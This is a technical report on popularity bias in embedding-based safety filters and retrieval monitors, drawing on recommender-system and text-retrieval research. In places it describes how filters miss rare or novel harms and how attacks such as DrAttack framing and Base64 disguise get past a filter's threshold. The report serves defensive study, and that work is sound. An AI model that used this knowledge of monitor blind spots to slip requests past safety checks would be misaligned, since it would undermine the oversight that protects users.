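# Popularity bias in embedding-based safety filters and retrieval monitors

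## What embedding-based filters do, and what popularity bias would mean for them

A safety filter flags or blocks individual requests or outputs as harmful. Companies put these filters in front of chatbots, and social platforms run them on posts and videos. Many filters use embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that represent texts, images or videos. The model that produces the embeddings gives similar content nearby vectors. A filter can therefore flag a new request because its vector is close to those of known harmful requests, even if they share almost no words.

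The term popularity bias comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products and tend to neglect unpopular ones. A filter that judges inputs by their closeness to known harms could have a similar fault, detecting harms with many known examples well and rare or new harms poorly. A filter has popularity bias if its recall (the share of harmful inputs it flags) falls as a kind of harm (a group of harmful inputs that share one purpose or subject) gets rarer, by more than the difficulty of detecting that harm explains. The definition accounts for difficulty because rare harms may also be harder to detect.

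### One request, from text to verdict

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter for requests to a chatbot. The filter first checks the request for disguised text, such as text in Base64 (a code that turns plain text into strings of letters and digits), and decodes what it finds. An embedding model then computes a vector for each word or piece of a word and averages these into one vector of 384 numbers. Finally, the filter divides that vector by its length, which leaves only its direction.

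Direction is what counts in cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between two embeddings, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. For embeddings *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

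The simplest version of Reflex-Guard multiplies each of the 384 numbers in the request's embedding by a weight learned from 26,000 labelled prompts, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. It does not compare the request with individual stored examples. The filter blocks the request if the probability is 0.25 or higher. The whole process takes about 38 milliseconds, 35 of them for the embedding. The most accurate version, which uses a more elaborate classifier, caught 95.9% of the harmful test prompts.

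A filter that does compare examples needs a threshold too, and no one threshold suits every embedding model. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity of randomly paired prompts under 11 models. The average was 0.09 for one model and 0.72 for another. A cut-off of 0.7 would be strict for the first model but would match more than half of random pairs for the second.

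### Four decision rules

Filters differ most in how they get from a vector to a verdict, and for rare harms the choice could matter a good deal.

A *classifier trained on embeddings*, like the one in Reflex-Guard, keeps no examples after training. A rare kind of harm affects its output only through the small effect that kind had on the weights. If harmful requests have something in common in the embedding space, the classifier may learn it and still detect rare kinds of harm, including kinds that never appeared in training.

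Other filters compare new inputs with a library of labelled examples. Systems that judge a request, an action or a stream of traffic this way are called retrieval monitors. The simplest ones use the input's highest similarity to any known harm. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the system blocks a prompt once its similarity to a stored unsafe prompt exceeds a threshold. A harm with one stored example can therefore trigger a block as surely as a harm with ten thousand. A harm with no similar example in the library gets through, however blatant it is.

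A *vote among the k nearest stored examples* is less kind to the lone example. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, built a filter of this sort with a very small library, and Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out its arithmetic. The library holds 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and the 13 nearest vote. Closer neighbours count for more:

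$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1-\cos(x, x_i)}$$

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful neighbour and 0 for a harmless one. kNNGuard applies the formula to both embeddings and a language model's internal activations, then combines the scores. In a hypothetical case, a request's neighbours are the only stored example of a rare harm, at similarity 0.8, and twelve harmless prompts at 0.6. The harmful example gets weight 5, the harmless ones get 2.5 each, and the score is 5/35, or 0.14. The request passes, although a highest-similarity rule with a cut-off of 0.75 would have blocked it. With enough common examples nearby, the rare one may drop out of the list of neighbours, an effect called crowding in this report. A library of 50 harmful prompts can also hold at most 50 kinds of harm.

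*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version developed at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. It has 40,000 past cases. The 16 nearest to a post may vote, but each case has its own similarity threshold and doesn't vote if the match is too weak. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. This is a sensible way to handle novelty, since a post unlike anything in the library may be harmless or may be a harm nobody has recorded yet.

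The remaining rule gives *retrieved examples to a language-model judge*, which delivers the verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky. In one set-up, the judge received the ten closest posts for each moderation label, along with safe posts. This quota prevents common labels from pushing out rare ones, but common kinds of post within a label can still push out rare kinds. Another set-up used the posts closest to each label's average embedding, which are the most typical, so it left out unusual posts. Unlike a simple vote, a judge can use its general training when the examples don't help.

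### Rare in what?

A harm may be rare in *traffic*, meaning that few people ask for it. This alone does not cause a miss, because an operator can write examples of requests that almost never occur. But the examples often come from traffic. Xiaohongshu's library grows out of its moderation logs, so harms that are scarce in the logs will tend to be scarce in the library.

Thin coverage in the *reference library*, or in a classifier's training data, is a separate issue. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories and found plenty on fraud and hacking but far too little on animal-related crimes and self-harm, even though self-harm is not an obscure subject. A topic with a small share of a dataset can also still have many examples. Financial data makes up only 0.64% of the 528,916 labelled requests in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), but that is 3,372 examples, many times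 more than kNNGuard's whole library.

Some harms are absent from the *list of harm categories*. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a test set for harmful Chinese content, kept the most frequent categories in a detection database and merged some closely related ones. Scores on such a test can't reveal failures on the categories it left out. A harm can also fall within a listed category but be missing from the library. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter at the security company Sangfor with ten fixed harm categories, and uses "un-addressed category" to mean a specific scenario within one of the ten that the filter's examples had not covered. A harm is novel if neither the training data nor the library contains an instance of it, whether or not it is on the list.

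Lastly, a subject may be rare in the embedding model's *training text*. A new drug's street name could be common in this week's traffic but almost absent from that text. As *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) notes, a rare word may appear in too few contexts for the model to learn an accurate embedding. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search methods, uses the term popularity bias for the tendency of embedding-based search to do well on famous names and badly on obscure ones. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict from an item's embedding alone whether searches would tend to miss it.

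The evidence on this kind of rarity is mixed. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity understates how similar *frequent* words are, compared with human judgement. Harm in a less common language can also remain quite detectable inside a model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) built classifiers from the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in widely used languages. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, the best classifier for Google's Gemma model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 93.3%. The figure for Meta's Llama was only 76.5%, so how detectable the harm is depends on the model.

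### Misses that have nothing to do with rarity

If a filter catches few requests of some rare kind, something other than their rarity could often be the cause.

The difference between a harmful prompt and a safe one may be subtle. Kim and colleagues paired unsafe prompts with safe ones that differ in a detail, such as stealing a car and stealing a car in a video game. Most embedding models placed those two very close together. Broad categories are also a problem. Requests for disinformation were scattered across the embedding space, apparently because the category ranges from false rumours to spam, while requests for personal data were tightly grouped. A scattered category needs more examples to cover it, even if it is common.

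Ahmed and colleagues tested their filter on 60 prompts from DrAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame. At the normal threshold of 0.25, the filter caught none of them. At 0.03, it caught all 60, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. So the embeddings did separate these attacks from ordinary requests, but the normal threshold was too high to catch them.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. Lu and colleagues revised the policy for posts that set men and women against each other, which changed the labels of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. The text of the posts stayed the same, but recall on high-risk posts fell from 67.8% to 52.5% for a comparison system that kept its old library. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that image-safety classifiers missed many cases of bias when a diverse group of raters set the standard.

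Ordinary engineering problems also cause misses. Ronchetti found that the part of kNNGuard that reads a model's activations fell almost to chance on long inputs, mainly because its stored examples were all short. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that a small update to an embedding model can silently break a toxicity classifier built on it.

This makes gaps between categories hard to interpret. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), safety models averaged an F1 (a combined score for missed harms and false alarms, from 0 to 100) of 71.5 on hate speech on Instagram and 27.3 on identity misrepresentation. The paper suggests under-representation as the reason. That may be right, but false identities are also hard to spot from text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer to comparing categories by frequency, but it tests models trained to refuse, not filters. The models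 gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time in categories with under 5% of the training data, against 16.5% in the others. The scarce categories may also have been harder.

Some evidence also goes against a simple link between a topic's rarity in training data and a classifier's accuracy on it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) withheld four risk topics from a classifier's training. The classifier did about as well on three of them as it did with full training, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%.

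### Recall by kind

A single recall figure can hide a popularity bias almost entirely. In a hypothetical example, a filter receives 10,000 harmful requests, of which 9,500 come from 10 common kinds and 500 come from 250 rare kinds, with two requests of each rare kind.

| | Kinds | Requests | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 9,500 | 9,120 | 96% |
| Rare | 250 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
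| All | 260 | 10,000 | 9,320 | 93.2% |

Overall recall is high, at 93.2%, but average recall across kinds of harm, with each kind weighted equally, is (10 × 96 + 250 × 40) / 260, or about 42%. Overall recall would still be 91.2% if the filter missed every rare request.

Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. Of the 680 misses in the example, 380 belong to common kinds, so an operator who only wants fewer misses might reasonably start with those. The average over kinds matters more if some of the rare kinds are much worse than the common ones, or if an attacker can search for requests that get through. That average is also noisy, because with two requests per kind, recall for any one kind can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

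*Iris Content Guard* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing conversations, is an example of such reporting. It gives recall for each of 14 harm categories with the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags) capped at 5%. Without the cap, a filter could achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything. The system caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall, 86.5% of those about sexual content and 75.3% of those about self-harm. However, the categories are broad and divide requests by subject, not by frequency.

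One has to look to another field for a breakdown by frequency. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tested software that suggests standard medical terms for clinical notes. The right term appeared among the top ten suggestions 43.90% of the time if it had occurred in more than ten training notes, and 7.74% of the time if it had occurred in one or two. The software could not get 9.66% of the test cases right, because the correct term had never occurred in training.

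Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for a safety filter, one that sorts kinds of harm by frequency, allows for difficulty and measures recall on each. The closest is an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who varied the ratio between the most and least common labels while keeping the library at 40,000 cases and the test posts the same. Recall on the worst label fell from 76.6% at a ratio of 1:1 to 51.4% at 8:1. Since the posts did not change, their difficulty cannot explain the drop, so this is good evidence that an unbalanced library can by itself cause misses in a vote. Filling the library with near-duplicates hurt about as much as the imbalance did.

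But the labels in that experiment were four levels of risk within one subject, including "safe", rather than separate kinds of harm. The worst label may not have been the scarcest. Even at 8:1, the scarcest label would still have at least 1,600 cases, far more than a harm with two examples or none. The evidence about harms that rare is indirect and has to come from recommender systems, text search, and existing filters and monitors.

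## Recommender systems: how popularity bias arises, is measured and is reduced

Research on popularity bias in recommender systems goes back to at least 2008 and grew rapidly from around 2018. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 123 papers and found that the field still had no agreed definition of the term.

Under one definition, a system is biased if it recommends popular items "even more frequently than their popularity would warrant". This requires a standard for how much attention popularity warrants, and it is unclear how to apply one to a system that shows everyone the bestsellers. Other papers count any strong emphasis on popular items as bias, and some use the term for the skew in the training data. Klimashevskaia and colleagues prefer to say that a recommender has popularity bias if its focus on popular items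 makes it less valuable or harms someone with a stake in it, because popular items are often good recommendations. Some films, for example, are obscure because few people would like them.

The earlier definition for filters works like the "warrant" definition, with difficulty as the standard. It doesn't need a clause about consequences, because missing a harm is a failure whether the harm is rare or common.

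### How the skew grows

Some products are popular before any algorithm recommends them, because they are better, cheaper or more heavily advertised. The problem is that a recommender can exaggerate the difference. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, give an example from Douban, a Chinese review site, where the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions. A standard recommender trained on that data gave those items over 99.7% of the places in its recommendation lists, and gave the top 0.6% of items alone more than 63%.

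The "frequently bought together" lists in online shops are a simple example of popularity bias. Pairs that include a bestseller appear most often in the sales records, so they make up most of the recommendations. Recommendations can amplify this bias even when niche products benefit. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a field test at a North American retailer in which recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones more, so sales became less diverse overall.

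Recommendations then affect the clicks that the next version of the model trains on, because people click on what they see and items near the top of a list get more clicks. In simulations, this feedback loop strengthened popularity bias over time with some algorithms and weakened it with others. Heuer and colleagues (2021) audited YouTube with bots that followed chains of recommended videos, and found that later videos in a chain were more popular and further off topic.

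The loop is hard to detect from the data alone because the feedback is *missing not at random*. The system is more likely to have a user's reaction to an item if it showed them the item and if they liked it, since people tend to rate things they like. An obscure film with no clicks looks the same in the records whether a thousand people ignored it or the system never showed it to anyone.

### How popularity gets into the embeddings

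Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which works from records of who clicked on what and needs no information about the items. Every user and every item gets an embedding, and training adjusts these vectors until they reproduce the clicks. The score of item *i* for user *u* is usually the dot product of their embeddings, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product grows with the lengths of the vectors.

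Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, explain how a common training method, pairwise ranking, puts popularity into these vectors. Each training example consists of a user *u*, an item *i* that the user clicked and an item *j* that the user did not click. Training minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma(s), \qquad s = e_u \cdot e_i - e_u \cdot e_j, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s)}$$

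The loss *L* is small if the clicked item scores well above the other one. Each training step moves the vectors a little in the direction that lowers *L*. For the clicked item, calculus gives

$$\Delta e_i \propto -\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = \sigma(-s)\, e_u$$

So a click pulls the item's vector towards the user's vector. The unclicked item gets an equal push in the opposite direction. Early in training all scores are close to zero, and σ(−*s*) is about one half. Adding up the pulls from all the users who clicked item *i* gives

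$$\Delta e_i \propto \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{u \in U_i} e_u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Pop}(i)\;\bar{e}_{U_i}$$

Here *U<sub>i</sub>* is the set of those users, Pop(*i*) is how many there are, and the last term is their average vector. The total pull is therefore the item's popularity times the average vector of these users.

The audience of a very popular item includes a large share of all users, so the average of their vectors is close to the average for all users. Popular items are all pulled in about the same direction, and more strongly the more popular they are. A niche item has a small, particular audience, whose average vector may point in any direction.

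The pushes strengthen this pattern. If training draws one random unclicked item for every click, an average item gets about as many pushes as pulls. When the average item has 100 clicks, an item with 1,000 clicks gets 1,000 pulls and roughly 100 pushes, so it moves towards the average user. An item with 10 clicks gets 10 pulls and also roughly 100 pushes, so on balance it moves away.

The derivation assumes that the average user vector is not zero at the start, which is almost certain with random starting values, and that its direction stays fairly stable early in training. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that popular items have typical audiences. Liu and colleagues appeal to the law of large numbers here, but a large audience need not be representative. For example, a children's film can have many viewers who differ from other users. The argument is safest for items that nearly everybody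 has clicked.

Still, the predicted pattern shows up in a trained model. Liu and colleagues define the popularity direction as the difference between the average embedding of the most popular items and that of the least popular, scaled to length 1:

$$e_{pop} = \frac{\bar{e}_{head} - \bar{e}_{tail}}{\|\bar{e}_{head} - \bar{e}_{tail}\|}$$

The popularity direction comes from comparing the embeddings of popular and unpopular items, which might be the top and bottom 5%. One test used LightGCN, a widely used recommender that blends the vectors of users and items connected by clicks, trained on about a million film ratings from the MovieLens site. The correlation between an item's popularity and how far its embedding extends along this direction was 0.99. Some correlation was inevitable given how the direction is defined, but the definition doesn't force the items in between to fall almost on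 a straight line.

This creates a problem for users with niche tastes. If a user's vector points even slightly along the popularity direction, popular items get a score bonus that grows with their popularity. A few popular items in the user's history may be enough to tilt the vector this way, since those items have long vectors that weigh heavily in training.

Liu and colleagues propose adjusting each user's vector with two learned numbers while leaving the item embeddings unchanged. One number shifts the vector along the popularity direction, generally backwards. The other shifts it along a preference direction, the average of the items in the user's own history that the model scores highest. On data from the Chinese shopping site Tmall, this reduced the average popularity of LightGCN's top ten recommendations from 1,643 interactions to 1,001. Accuracy, measured by mean reciprocal rank (the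 average of one divided by the position of the first correct item), rose from 0.067 to 0.074. Four other recommenders also improved on both measures.

The popularity direction is real, but most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the preference direction. In a simpler recommender on the same data, the full correction raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.0599 to 0.0677. Leaving the popularity adjustment out of the final user vectors lowered it only to 0.0672, whereas leaving out the preference adjustment lowered it to 0.0591, slightly below the uncorrected score.

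### Why fewer dimensions make it worse

Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying the whole table of predicted scores, which has a row for each user and a column for each item. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern has one number for every user and one for every item, and its entry for a given user and item is the product of their two numbers and the pattern's strength.

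They trained three recommenders on three datasets and compared the item numbers in the strongest pattern with the items' popularity. The cosine similarity was above 0.98 throughout. They also proved that the similarity must be high if popularity follows a steep power law, in which the item at rank *g* has popularity proportional to *g*<sup>−α</sup>. For α above 2 the bound is

$$\cos(r, q_1) \ge \sqrt{\frac{2-\zeta(\alpha)}{\zeta(2\alpha)}}$$

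where *r* lists the popularities, *q*<sub>1</sub> lists the item numbers in the strongest pattern and ζ is the Riemann zeta function, the sum of 1/*n*<sup>α</sup> over all whole numbers *n* from 1. At α = 3 the bound is about 0.89.

A recommender with short embeddings can represent only a few patterns, and it captures the strongest first. For example, if five users have clicked item A and one of them has also clicked item B, two-dimensional embeddings can reproduce these clicks exactly. With one dimension, the least-squares fit gives B a score of 0.28 for the user who clicked it and 0.22 for the four who did not, while A scores at least 0.95 for every user. The scores for B therefore barely distinguish the user who clicked it from the others.

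Training time also affects popularity bias, for the same reason. Lin and colleagues observed that the strongest pattern grows quickly and the others slowly, so popularity bias is severe at first and then declines. Many of the weaker patterns were still growing when training ended.

Real popularity data often does not follow a pure power law. In *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, Lyubinin (2025) extended the theorem to any popularity distribution and proved both upper and lower bounds. Under some distributions, popularity may match the single strongest pattern only weakly and be spread over several of the top patterns instead, which would make it harder to remove by correcting one direction.

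### Four measures and a small example

Researchers have used dozens of measures of popularity bias, and four common ones show how the measures differ. Let *s*(*i*) be the popularity of item *i*, *R<sub>u</sub>* the list of items recommended to user *u*, and *H<sub>u</sub>* the items in that user's history.

*Average popularity* takes the mean popularity of each user's list and averages it over all users:

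$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{|R_u|}\sum_{i \in R_u} s(i)$$

*Catalogue coverage* is the number of different items that the system recommends to anyone, divided by the number of items in the catalogue.

The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the recommendations fall on the items. Sort the *n* items from least to most recommended and let *c<sub>k</sub>* be the number of times the system recommends the *k*-th:

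$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k-n-1)\,c_k}{n\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k}$$

It is 0 if all items get the same number of recommendations and close to 1 if a single item in a large catalogue gets them all.

*Popularity lift* compares a user's recommendations with the user's own history. If the mean popularity is *m*(*R<sub>u</sub>*) for the list and *m*(*H<sub>u</sub>*) for the history, then

$$PL(u) = \frac{m(R_u) - m(H_u)}{m(H_u)}$$

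In this example, a catalogue has five films, A to E, with 100, 60, 20, 15 and 5 views, and four users each get two recommendations. System 1 recommends A and B to three of the users and A and C to the fourth. System 2 recommends D and E to everyone. The last row of the table is for a user who got A and B from System 1 and whose history consists of B and C.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
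| Average popularity | 75 | 10 |
| Catalogue coverage | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Popularity lift for one user | 1.00 | −0.75 |

System 1 amplifies the skew, since the views themselves have a Gini coefficient of only 0.47. System 2 appears to reduce popularity bias very well if judged only by average popularity, but it covers less of the catalogue, concentrates its recommendations more and gives this user films far more obscure than the user prefers.

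Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* that the usual measures of popularity bias across the field capture three different things: how popular the recommended items are, how evenly the system spreads its recommendations, and how well the items' popularity fits each user. A method reported as progress on one may have made another worse.

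Even popularity lift, which belongs to the third group, has weaknesses because it depends only on averages. It can't distinguish someone who watches blockbusters and very obscure films from someone who watches moderately popular ones, and one huge hit can distort it. Schirmer and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of popularity in a user's recommendations with that in the user's history. If half of the recommended items fall below a certain popularity, half of the items in the history should too, and the same applies to any other share. Their calibration error is the average squared gap between the two shares.

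Pushing recommendations away from popular items can make them worse. Schirmer and colleagues tested SASRec, a recommender that predicts the next item in a sequence, on four datasets. On three of them, its recommendations were, if anything, less popular than what users had chosen before. They then found a popularity direction in the model's internal activations, using a subtraction much like Liu and colleagues', and pushed all users away from popular items by the same amount. This raised the calibration error on the million-rating MovieLens data from 0.211 to 0.434, while adjusting the size and sign of the push for each user lowered it to 0.176. The uniform push did help on a larger MovieLens dataset.

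### Tests that count every item equally

None of these four measures shows whether the system finds the right rare item. That requires a measure of accuracy and a test whose results aren't dominated by common items. If researchers split their data at random, the test set has the same skew as the training set, and a model can score well by recommending popular items.

Many researchers therefore also test on data in which each item appears about equally often. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses an Amazon book review test set with ten interactions for every book. The training data is still skewed, with 1,170 interactions for the most popular book and 5 for the least popular. Averaging over such a test set has much the same effect as averaging recall over kinds of harm.

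A recommender's score can depend heavily on the choice of test set. Lin and colleagues tested a plain recommender on data from the Brazilian news site Globo using NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct items near the top of the list. The model scored 0.1709 on a random split and 0.0028 on a balanced test set. The first score alone doesn't show how poorly the model performed outside the popular articles.

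A better solution is to show people randomly chosen items and record how they react, which also removes the effect of the system's usual selection of items. Two small public datasets, Yahoo! R3 and Coat, include such data. Collecting it at scale is difficult because it means showing users many bad recommendations.

Balanced tests often leave out the least popular items. Zhu and colleagues dropped users and items with fewer than 20 interactions from the four datasets they prepared themselves, and Liu and colleagues set the minimum at 10. Such thresholds are common and make experiments more stable, but they mean that an "unpopular" item in this literature often has a fair number of interactions rather than two or none.

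### Correcting the bias

Klimashevskaia and colleagues group the corrections by whether they are applied before, during or after training. The simplest ones change the data before training, for instance by sampling it more evenly or removing the most popular items. Corrections during training are the most common.

**Reweighting.** Inverse propensity scoring gives more weight to clicks that were unlikely to occur. The propensity θ is the probability that a user clicks an item that is relevant to them. If the item is relevant with probability γ, a click occurs with probability γθ. Dividing each click by θ gives an expected value of γθ/θ = γ, so on average the weighted clicks measure relevance without the effect of exposure.

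That works if the propensities are correct, but nobody can observe them. They are usually estimated by dividing an item's popularity by that of the most popular item. For the Amazon books, each click on the least popular book then gets a weight of 1,170/5 = 234. This gives every book the same total weight, but the rarest books have only five clicks each, so a single chance click counts 234 times. The estimate also treats low popularity as a sign of low exposure, although readers may have seen the book and not been interested.

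Researchers limit the damage by clipping, which sets a minimum for θ. Zhu and colleagues instead mix each propensity with the average over all items and phase in the weights, so that the model can first learn good embeddings from the unweighted data. The table gives their LightGCN results as recall in the top ten recommendations, which is the share of a user's relevant items that appear among those ten. The test sets were balanced, though only approximately for MovieLens.

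| Dataset | No weights | Plain | Clipped | Mixed and gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.069 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Gowalla (places) | 0.106 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.150 |
| MovieLens-10M (films) | 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.135 |

Plain reweighting helped a lot on two of these datasets and hurt performance on the third, where popularity was much more uneven. It can score very poorly on ordinary test data. Liu and colleagues found that it cut LightGCN's mean reciprocal rank on Yelp reviews from 0.077 to 0.027. On a balanced Yelp test set, Zhu and colleagues found that it raised recall from 0.028 to 0.035. The two teams also trained their models differently, so the difference in test sets may not fully explain the difference in results.

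**Penalties in training.** Another approach adds a loss term that grows when scores follow popularity too closely. Lin and colleagues penalise the strength of the strongest pattern in the score table. This raised NDCG from 0.149 to 0.175 on a balanced MovieLens test and from 0.357 to 0.386 on a random split, and barely increased training time. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy first rose and then fell. Popularity carries some information about quality, so removing its influence entirely is a mistake.

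**Causal models** start from a diagram of what causes a click, such as the match between user and item, the item's popularity and the user's tendency to follow the crowd. One method, MACR, then estimates what the score would be if only the match counted. In principle, this separates good reasons for popularity from bad ones, though it depends on the diagram, and Lin and colleagues object that unmeasured causes may make the diagram wrong. On their balanced MovieLens test, MACR improved a plain recommender's result from 0.149 to 0.165, but Liu and colleagues found that it halved LightGCN's accuracy on Yelp.

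**Re-ranking.** The last group of methods changes the trained model's output but not the model itself. One rule that Schirmer and colleagues tested divides an item's score by 1 + α*p*, where *p* is its popularity relative to the most popular item. With α = 1, the top item's score is halved and an obscure item's score hardly changes. Re-ranking takes little computation and is easy to undo, but it can't do much for a rare item that the model has scored very low. In the tests, this rule also lowered accuracy somewhat and worsened the match with users' tastes.

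Recommender systems can also reduce popularity bias by using information about the items themselves. A new film has a plot, a cast and a genre before anyone clicks on it. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that methods based purely on clicks are generally considered more prone to popularity bias, and that descriptions or reviews can make up for the lack of clicks on rare items. This is encouraging for safety filters, which already work from content.

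### Few tests on real people

Klimashevskaia and colleagues' main objection to this literature is that almost all of it consists of offline experiments on stored data, very often film ratings. Such experiments can show that a method recommends fewer popular items, but not that anyone is better off as a result. The cut-off for "popular" also varies, from the top 20% of items in many papers to the top 1% in others.

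The few studies with people give reason for caution about recommending less popular items. Steck (2011) asked 20 people to rank lists of recommendations and found that even a small shift towards rare items made the lists seem less useful. In Lee and Lee (2015), a method designed for novelty lowered the average relevance rating from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5. Cremonesi and colleagues (2014) had 382 people use a simulated hotel-booking site. When every hotel was available, recommending the most popular ones satisfied people best. In high season, when the popular hotels were full, a mixed method did better.

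Klimashevskaia and others ran a re-ranking method on a film streaming service for several months. Users watched more diverse films, and the click-through rate did not fall.

The objection is weaker for filters, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the sender's taste. Labelled test data can therefore settle more of the question, even though raters disagree.

### What carries over to a safety filter

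In a recommender that uses dot products, popular items can rank higher partly because their vectors are long. Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so a filter that uses it does not have this problem.

Popularity bias in the direction of the vectors can remain when items are ranked by cosine similarity. For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, the first number might measure popularity and the second a real interest. A popular item is at (3, 1) and a niche item at (0.3, 1). For a user at (0.5, 1), the popular item has the higher dot product, 2.5 to 1.15, but the niche item has the higher cosine similarity, 0.99 to 0.71. If training has moved the user's vector to (2, 1), the popular item has the higher cosine similarity as well, 0.99 to 0.69.

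Zhu and colleagues tested a method called TTEN, which scales item embeddings to equal length when it makes recommendations. On all six of their main datasets, TTEN had higher recall in the top ten than MACR and another causal method, and their own reweighting method did better still. Equalizing length seems to help a good deal but to leave room for improvement through changes in training, although these methods also differ in other ways.

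A more basic difference is where the embeddings come from. A collaborative filter learns an item's vector from clicks, so the item's popularity affects the vector. A safety filter usually takes its vectors from a general model that computes them from the content, so storing a thousand examples of one scam does not change the vector of a single example of another. The derivation by Liu and colleagues therefore does not apply to a library of such vectors. Any popularity bias there must come from the embedding model's training text or from how the filter uses the neighbours.

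The comparison with recommender systems applies more closely to a classifier trained on embeddings. In a simple linear classifier, each training example adds a multiple of its embedding to the weights. A kind of harm with 1,000 examples therefore changes the weights 100 times as often as one with 10, just as clicks change an item's vector. These changes get smaller once the classifier gets the common kind right, which gives the rare kind some influence. Fine-tuning the embedding model itself on past harms could bring back the recommender's problem more fully, since the vectors would then depend on the number of examples of each kind.

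The feedback loop carries over to safety filters with any type of embedding. If human reviewers see only what the filter flags, and their verdicts become its new examples, the filter keeps gaining examples of the harms it already catches but gets none of the kinds it misses. In the records, those missed harms look exactly like harmless traffic. An operator can break the loop by sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged inputs, much as Yahoo! R3 and Coat use random recommendations, though a very rare harm would seldom appear in a sample of any practical size.

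## Text retrieval: rare names and crowded subjects

Text search resembles a safety filter more than a recommender does, because its embeddings also come from content rather than clicks. A dense retriever embeds every passage in a collection, embeds the question, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A retrieval monitor does the same with a request and a library of cases. Popular items can still have an advantage, because the embedding model may represent rare names poorly or common items may crowd rare ones out of the results.

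### Rare names

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) ran the standard experiment on rare names in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They built EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. They chose 24 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters, wrote a question template for each ("Where was [E] born?") and filled it with up to 1,000 names. The systems then searched English Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and a search succeeded if the answer appeared in the top 20.

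The dense retriever was DPR, which has separate embedding models for questions and passages. It was compared with BM25, an old keyword method that adds up a weight for every word the question and passage share. A word that occurs in *n* of *N* passages gets a weight of roughly ln(*N*/*n*), before adjustments for repetition and passage length. In a collection of 21 million passages, a name that occurs in ten of them gets a weight of 14.6, and a word that occurs in two million gets 2.4. Rare names are therefore among the easiest things for BM25 to find.

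| Top-20 accuracy (%) | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (ordinary search queries) | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2 | 85.0 |

This version of DPR was trained only on Natural Questions. Training DPR on four question sets raised its average on EntityQuestions to 56.7%, still far below BM25's.

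To see whether rarity was the cause, Sciavolino and colleagues sorted the entities into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia links to each one. DPR did well on the most common names and got worse quickly as names became rarer, while BM25's accuracy depended much less on frequency. The question wording was the same for every group, and BM25 could find the passages about rare names, so those passages were not especially hard to find. With BM25 as a rough measure of difficulty, DPR's decline looks like popularity bias as defined for filters.

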